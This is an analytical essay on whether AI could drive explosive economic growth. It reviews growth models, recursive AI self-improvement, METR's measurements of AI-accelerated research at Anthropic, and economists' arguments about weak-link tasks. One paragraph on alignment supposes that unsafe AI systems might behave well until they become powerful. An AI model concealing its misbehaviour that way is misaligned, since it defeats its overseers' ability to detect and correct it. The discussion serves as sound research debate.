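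| AI is too hard to align with people's intentions | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Agencies' past errors have been small or unbiased |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | More artificial workers raise output even without new ideas |
| Customers prefer human work | Very unlikely | Too few services depend on it |
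| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them replaced labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

If nine obstacles each had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, and the chances were independent, the probability that none of them blocked it would be only 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chances are not independent, because most of them depend on how good large amounts of machine intelligence turn out to be at getting around bottlenecks. This makes the probability that none of them blocks growth higher than 39%.

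Their rating for scarce inputs relies heavily on judgment, as do the other ratings. Growth rates have risen by about one and a half powers of ten, or roughly thirtyfold, since the early farming era, and then slow population growth became a limit. Counting that as one bottleneck in one and a half powers of ten, they calculate a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises tenfold again. They then lower the figure because they can't identify an input that would run short soon enough. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and touched 15%, so physical expansion would need to be only about twice as fast as growth that has already occurred. The comparison is helpful, although China was copying machinery and methods that already existed elsewhere.

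The objection about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is that poor safety methods could make the transformation smaller. If firms can't trust AI systems to do as they are told, they may decline to use them, or keep people in charge of important decisions and so slow everything to human speed. But if unsafe systems behave well until they become powerful, firms would deploy them without noticing a problem. Erdil and Besiroglu do not think the evidence for such behaviour is strong enough to take it for granted.

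They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI automates nearly all work, and call anything under 20% unreasonably low. Their introduction puts it more loosely, giving about even odds that widespread automation *and* explosive growth will both happen. Both statements can be true only if automation is nearly certain, which the paper does not argue.

In their debate, Besiroglu and Clancy used a stricter definition, which required growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the probability of such growth at 65%, and ended by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. He accepted that the models predict faster growth, but he doubted that economists should trust them so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. He also expected many small obstacles to add up, even if no single one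 was decisive.

### Growth before full automation

Full automation is an extreme assumption, so it matters how much growth would come before it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the transition. In the model, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI. A hypothetical planner sets the level of investment to maximise the value people get from consumption over time.

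Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks. They then added obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

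An economy that has automated 30% of its tasks has to keep automating to sustain growth of 20% a year. On a simple formula from Erdil and Besiroglu, with GATE's default elasticity, even an unlimited supply of those tasks would raise output only about two and a half times, the equivalent of five years of growth at 20%. Latham-Proença estimates how fast the economy would grow if automation stopped partway. Interpolating between 2% growth now and 18% with full automation, he gets 7.7% if machines take over half of the remaining human tasks and 12.1% if they take over three-quarters.

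GATE's results also depend on enormous investment. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Planned investment in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced, was $500 billion in total. In the default simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. They took the investment gap as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI, but conceded that investors might see something the model leaves out. That explanation seems at least as plausible, because the model omits robotics and the slow spread of technology through firms, and including them would lower the return on spending so much so soon.

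### The evidence of long-run history

A separate argument starts from the distant past. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993: more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to this pattern. In its simplest form,

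growth rate = *a* × *Y*^*B*,

where *a* is a constant and *B* measures the strength of the feedback. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, so a tenfold larger economy grows about three and a half times as fast. Taken literally, an economy growing by 3% today would become infinite in 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years.

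Nobody expects output to become infinite. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made the same point as a joke in 1960, when they projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead because richer families had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people. AI could restore this feedback loop by letting output buy more workers again.

Tom Davidson built on this idea in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He acknowledged that output per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, but argued that this gives no good reason to rule out growth above 30%. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Open Philanthropy also helped to fund their own paper, so these are not wholly separate opinions. (Clancy worked there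 too, and disagreed.)

Robin Hanson described distinct modes of growth instead of one smooth curve. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that impatience limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in a fast one. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch in about 150 years. In his 2001 model of machine intelligence, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, growth rises from 4.3% a year to near the rate at which computing improves, which was then about 40%.

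In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected to the smooth curve because estimates of output and population thousands of years ago are too rough to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and then of industry. A smooth curve implies that accelerating growth is normal and the past century is an interruption. Separate jumps may each have had their own cause, so two past jumps don't imply that a third is coming.

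Roodman replied in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals one, when any value above zero is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. That is mathematically correct, but the size of *B* still matters. If *B* is 0.1, an economy growing by 3% a year would take over 300 years to reach the singularity. Fitting a smooth curve to a series of upward jumps would also give a positive *B*, so the estimate can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Karnofsky's reply in *A note on historical economic growth* was more modest. He thought the data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, and was far from confident about it.

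Garfinkel's objection weakens the claim that history is heading towards explosive growth, but it doesn't affect the argument about machines replacing labour, which uses no ancient data. Even if growth rose in separate jumps, the one after 1820 raised world growth per person more than tenfold, though it took much longer than a decade.

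## Why automated research could speed up science

Machines that replaced workers could raise growth even if nobody discovered anything new. The comparison with the Scientific Revolution depends on AI that does research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

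Both forecasts have research running about ten times faster, and both include the time needed for work other than thinking. Amodei predicted a tenfold speed-up rather than an almost instant transformation partly because cells and animals take time to grow. He imagined AI systems designing experiments and directing laboratory robots or human staff to run them. He also argued that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so better drugs would get through sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expected physical work to hold research back, but thought that a vast supply of AI thinking would make up for much of this through better-chosen experiments and more simulation.

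The speedup from AI depends heavily on the share of a project's time spent on physical experiments. If experiments that nobody can hurry take up a tenth of the time, and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes ten times as fast. If they take up half the time, it finishes only twice as fast. Running many experiments side by side would help, but a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over twenty years would still take twenty years. Research in mathematics and software involves far less of this waiting.

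### Ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an *idea production function*, which relates new discoveries to the number of researchers and to what people already know. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*Ȧ* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is the improvement in a year, and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to research effort. If it is one, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements, and it is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

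*g* = *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

If *β* is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found this pattern in fields from farming to computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). By the end of the period they studied, maintaining the regular doubling of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

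A century of progress in a decade would therefore take much more than ten times as many researchers. Suppose human research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year and *λ* is one. Over a hundred years, people would do about 1,340 times as much research as they do in a year now. Fitting that into ten years would take about 134 times today's effort, sustained for the whole decade. If *λ* is only a half, it would take about a thousand times today's effort.

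AI could supply that many researchers quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold and the computation needed to train AI to a given level of performance falls by two-thirds. If the computation needed to run AI fell as fast, the number of AI researchers could grow tenfold a year. At that rate, an AI workforce equal in size to all of today's human researchers would grow 134-fold in little more than two years. So a shortage of researchers probably wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade. Slow experiments might, or AI might never become good enough at research for this arithmetic to apply.

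### When AI improves AI

The same function can describe AI research itself. Let *A* now be AI efficiency, the amount of work that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. With *A* in place of *L*, and leaving out a constant, the growth rate becomes

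*g* = *A*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β* = *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the returns to research effort exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. The results below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| *λ* | *β* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
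|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 20 years | Infinite |

With *β* at 0.8, the model predicts an infinite number of doublings within 7.7 years. Nothing real can double forever, so the model must fail before then, and the practical question is how many doublings happen first. With *β* at 1.2, there is no explosion, but AI still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years.

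Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express the condition as a single number, *r*, the number of times technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. In the terms used here, *r* equals *λ* ÷ *β*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one. The examples in the table have an *r* of 1.25, 1 and 0.83.

One estimate of *r* for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *λ* is one, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top. Other kinds of software give little more guidance, since past improvements imply an *r* of about 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition.

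AI could also improve chip design and, with robots, build chip factories. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how likely each kind of feedback would be to keep AI progress accelerating.

| What AI improves | Estimated *r* | Chance that this is enough alone | Chance when added to the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip design | About 4, before a further allowance for physical limits | 65% | 75% |
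| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

An *r* of 4 would settle the matter if it were reliable. But the percentages come from a self-described rough research note, and they leave out regulation and all other human constraints on progress. The note gives only 65% for chip design, and it lowers its estimate of *r* because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. MacAskill contributed to both the note and the century-in-a-decade claim, so the two are not independent opinions.

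### Feedback across the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, extends the argument from AI to the economy. It models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can write better algorithms and design better chips. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power.

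In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. "Explosive" here means that growth keeps accelerating, so growth could count as explosive long before it reached 30% a year. They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, simulated output became infinite, which is called a singularity, within six years.

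The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which nobody has achieved. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account of the same work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that the six-year result ignores bottlenecks. The calculation assumes that plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work, so tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. They consider such bottlenecks important, but show that automating further tasks fast enough could offset them. They also say that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

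On the same assumption, growth would become explosive if AI automated only 13% of tasks in every sector, and automating 8% would double the steady rate of growth. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in chip design than elsewhere.

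Machines have already taken over most of the work of 1800 without setting off explosive growth, presumably because people moved on to new tasks, which preserved labour's share of income. If AI led to new human tasks just as quickly, automating 13% of today's tasks would not have the effect that the model predicts.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Basil Halperin, who worked on the NBER paper, is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Their paper asks how strong the feedback within AI research is now, because they think a strong enough version could have consequences on the scale of the Enlightenment. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in the number of human researchers, the supply of chips or other outside inputs. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed one:

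- the return to research, which is *r* again;
- the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable;
- the rise in capability when AI becomes more efficient.

One estimate puts the return to research at about one, because AI efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

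Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have to be at least ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

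The margin is thinner than it looks because the return to research is uncertain. One cited estimate has AI efficiency rising tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% a point to about 7%. A fourfold gain would then be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

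In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose that training a model requires two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost halves, but further improvements to the cheap part would save almost nothing. Experiments could limit progress in a similar way, because AI research needs them as much as other sciences do. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models took 10%.

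They also think the acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then become much better at improving AI while medicine advanced at its usual pace. A century of mathematics in a decade would be extraordinary, but much narrower than the change MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

### What AI does in AI research so far

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It released the figure with three measurements of the pace of AI development.

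Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not become much faster. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Delays in human response and review may explain why. By August, the agents that Anthropic employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did, but spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Claude also writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

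OpenAI has published a chart of what its typical researcher spends on coding agents. According to Willison (2026), this spending rose from about $150 a day in June to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that it rose because staff had gained access to a new model. The chart doesn't show how much more researchers discover by using the agents.

Outside tests have had less favorable results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous AI research. The study found weaknesses both in choosing ideas worth pursuing and in carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's.

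The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a narrower test by METR, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that they put in about 16 hours for each further 1% of speed, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 of computing, started from an advanced version and made only small gains.

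*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it picks quickly at first and then runs out of apples. A heavily optimised program has few easy improvements left, so the contest may understate what agents could do in a newer field. AI has improved at simpler research work, such as reproducing published results, which is much easier than finding new ones. On a benchmark that asks models to do this from the original code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

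The most informative measurement came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though that share is also very uncertain. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI alone would account for a rise to about 1.7 times, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August.

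Some Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised the company's reliance on staff surveys, because earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools even slowed experienced programmers down. If the real gain over Cunningham's 16 points were twofold instead of fourfold, each point would have added only about 4% on average, below even the 7% threshold. But the baselines differ, and most of the doubling seems to have happened within a year, so the gain from each new point may be well above that average.

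METR's estimate also has problems. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and improvement before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

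His reason for secrecy is plausible, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. CSET also thinks an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. METR's figures can't show whether one is coming either, because a pace that doubles once and then levels off would look the same in its first year as one that keeps doubling.

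## Why tasks that resist automation could hold growth down

Faster research raises economic growth only as far as the rest of the economy can use the results. Several economists expect AI to become extremely capable but doubt that growth will explode soon. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, London School of Economics professor Garicano says AI is very likely as big a revolution as the industrial one, but however many cancer drugs it invents, each must still go through years of trials and regulatory approval. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, expects AGI in his lifetime but thinks even a doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking.

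Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make the most detailed case that tasks that resist automation could hold growth down. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, so some of the doubts about rapid growth come from people who work close to the technology.

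Their main reason is that some tasks will resist automation for a long time, and the economy can't do without them. Economists call such tasks weak links.

### How a few slow tasks can limit output

The elasticity of substitution can describe tasks as well as capital and labour. Suppose that production takes many equally important tasks, and that the elasticity between them is 0.5. Output is then

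*Y* = 1 ÷ (the average of 1/*Y*ᵢ),

where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done. A driver's average speed over a journey of equal stages follows the same formula. If half the stages become instantaneous, the journey takes half as long and the average speed doubles. Nothing anyone does to those stages can raise it further.

Likewise, if half of all tasks become free and unlimited, output doubles. If the workers who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones and do them equally well, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and output doubles again.

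| Tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Yearly growth over 15 years | Output if freed workers move | Yearly growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5% | 4 times | 10% |
| 90% | 10 times | 17% | 100 times | 36% |

So weak links don't rule out explosive growth. In this example, output quadruples every time the share of tasks that need people halves, provided that the workers move. Growth of 30% a year would require that share to halve about every five years, and growth of 10% would require it to halve about every fourteen or fifteen. Much of the dispute is therefore about the last tasks, and how soon machines will be able to do them. (It also matters whether an accountant can become a good electrician, which the right-hand columns take for granted.)

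### Why spending moves to the slow tasks

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that spending shifts toward sectors where productivity grows slowly. Rinehart explains that these sectors still have to compete for workers with sectors where it grows quickly, so their wages rise, and so do their prices. As people get richer, they also tend to spend more on services.

Suppose half the tasks become ten times as productive and nobody changes jobs. Output rises by 82%, but the improved half's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. If the same tasks then become ten times as productive again, output rises by only another 9%.

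Computers seem to have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Businesses now use far more computing, but it has become so cheap that the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, used this idea to argue against Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, which Open Philanthropy had asked him to review. He argued that the better technologies get, the more people struggle with "what those technologies don't do", according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

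A cruder argument adds up sectors' shares of the economy. According to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the British and American economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be between 11% and 13%, because people wouldn't want twice as much banking. But the calculation assumes, rather than shows, that AI does little for care, construction and hospitality, and anyone who expects capable robots will reject that assumption.

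### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti, who are both at Stanford, tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. (This is Charles Jones, who published the idea production function in 1995.) In their model, either a machine or a person does each task, and each gets better at it over time. A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes equally cheap, so it gains nothing on the day of the switch. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Therefore

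TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × gap.

The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. Baseline growth covers people's own improvement and anything else that affects all tasks.

In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. To work out the other two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, but no agency keeps such figures. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports, to list 100 or more essential tasks for an industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

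Automation leaves the same workers with fewer tasks, which raises output per worker. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, so this effect is 1.7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. But output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by only 2.3%. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people:

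−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth since then would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the same tasks ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly without new tasks to use them on, which they acknowledge need not be true.

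The loss is at least 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and at least 134% with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second case, TFP would have fallen. Most of the growth disappears either way, but this conclusion depends heavily on the chatbot's estimate of how fast tasks moved to machines. If they moved only half as fast, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. An error that large seems possible, because there are few records of what share of office work machines did in 1957. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency.

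They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour costs the most. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find it easy to do work that people find hard, such as complex calculation, and hard to do work that people find easy. The assumption seems reasonable for arithmetic, but less obviously so for a chatbot that writes routine emails.

### Two simulations of the future

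The second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper adds a feedback loop. Automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. They simulate this loop twice.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

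In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly relative to people as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 percentage points. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite just before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this case, which Jones and Tonetti regard as extreme, the explosion takes forty years. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are not predictions.

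In both simulations, the final outcome depends on whether machines can ever do the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If they can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the first simulation, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from ordinary growth figures which one was coming.

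The first simulation is also close to the border of an explosion. In the middle case, where some task always needs people but their share shrinks towards zero, long-run growth is

*Φn* ÷ (1 − *Φ*),

where *n* is population growth and *Φ* measures the strength of the feedback. With *n* at 1% and *Φ* at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. Growth explodes if *Φ* exceeds one. On their approximate formula for *Φ*, raising the yearly automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% is enough to cross that line. The model therefore gives much better support to the claim that growth will speed up slowly than to any claim about where it will end.

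At its historical pace of 1.7% a year, automation halves the share of tasks that need people every 41 years. For output per person to keep growing by 10% a year, that share would have to halve about every ten years, roughly four times as fast. This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and that automated tasks cost nothing. The data since 1950 don't rule out AI automating tasks this quickly, but it would have to do so across the whole economy and not only in software.

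### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that ordinary growth theory allows an explosion. With a few innocuous-looking numbers, a textbook model will produce one. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
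- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first would require automation to spread far faster than it ever has, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes. Firms have usually taken decades to reorganise around a new technology.

The second assumption, about weak links, fails if buyers shift their spending to things that machines can't fully produce. Moll and Imas mention scarce physical inputs, "messy jobs" and relational goods. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) describes a book by three economists who argue that the messiest jobs, not the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI. Relational goods are those that people value partly because a person provides them. Imas told Patel that these will stay scarce even if most other things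 become plentiful, because people are scarce.

The third could fail if displaced workers had little to spend and firms saw no reason to expand. Imas has discussed on the podcast Empiricrafting two models in which AI makes growth negative. But the income displaced workers lost would go to someone else. Demand would collapse only if the owners of AI neither spent nor invested their gains, and investment such as building data centres and power stations is itself a form of demand.

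The argument is strongest on the first two assumptions and may not need the last two. A cyber attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would lower growth by about five percentage points once. Attacks could keep growth in single digits for fifteen years only if they were repeated and severe, or frightening enough to stop firms from using AI. On research, Trammell and Korinek found that automating production would be enough by itself to raise growth dramatically. Rapid technological progress would still make it far easier to get there within fifteen years.

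Moll and Imas regard growth above 10% as extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. They note that among Anthropic's own economic scenarios, only the "extreme" one reaches double-digit growth. They make no claim about the years around 2080 or 2100.

They recommend asking how much richer the world will be in fifteen years before working out the growth rate. A world twice as rich implies growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make the world ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty, which is also what automating 90% of tasks gives in the example above if workers stay put. This is a useful check on careless claims of 15% growth. But it tests a forecast against people's sense of what is plausible, which comes from living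 with growth of 2%. People in 1820 would probably have found a fourteenfold rise in world income hard to believe too.

Moll has also bet on his view, staking $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, who expects AI to fit a century of technological progress into a decade (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Andrew Ho, on Moll's side, staked $200,000 against $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas is not part of the bet. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Regaining output lost in a recession therefore doesn't count towards the 15%, and the population figure excludes AI systems.

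The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth, so the two sides need only disagree about whether the true chance is above or below that. The bet also sets a higher threshold for growth than the essay does. If growth ran at 12% a year from 2029, Moll and Imas would be wrong, but Moll would still collect his $10,000. MacAskill's side would collect any winnings in a much richer world, where the money might matter less, so a person could expect explosive growth and still turn down these odds.

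### Could better substitution or robots remove the limit?

Critics reply that tasks may be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti assume. Davidson and colleagues, for example, calculate their 13% threshold with an elasticity of substitution of one, at which no task is essential. Calculations by Jones and Tonetti show how much the elasticity matters. If AI could do all cognitive work without limit, and that work accounted for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

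Their evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks comes mostly from studies of capital and labour. A review they cite puts the average at 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over tasks. These estimates and the falling share of income paid to computers make a value below one quite credible. Still, the estimates describe decades in which machines couldn't do most jobs, and firms with far better machines might learn to redesign products around the tasks that remain.

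The calculation for cognitive work also leaves out the people automation displaces. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, and the elasticity were 0.3, output would rise by nearly half over ten years, or about 4% a year. That is far more than the headline figure implies, but well short of explosive growth.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He notes that their model has nothing particularly "AI" about it and would have looked familiar to an economist ten years earlier. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI in the model can't specifically speed up its own improvement.

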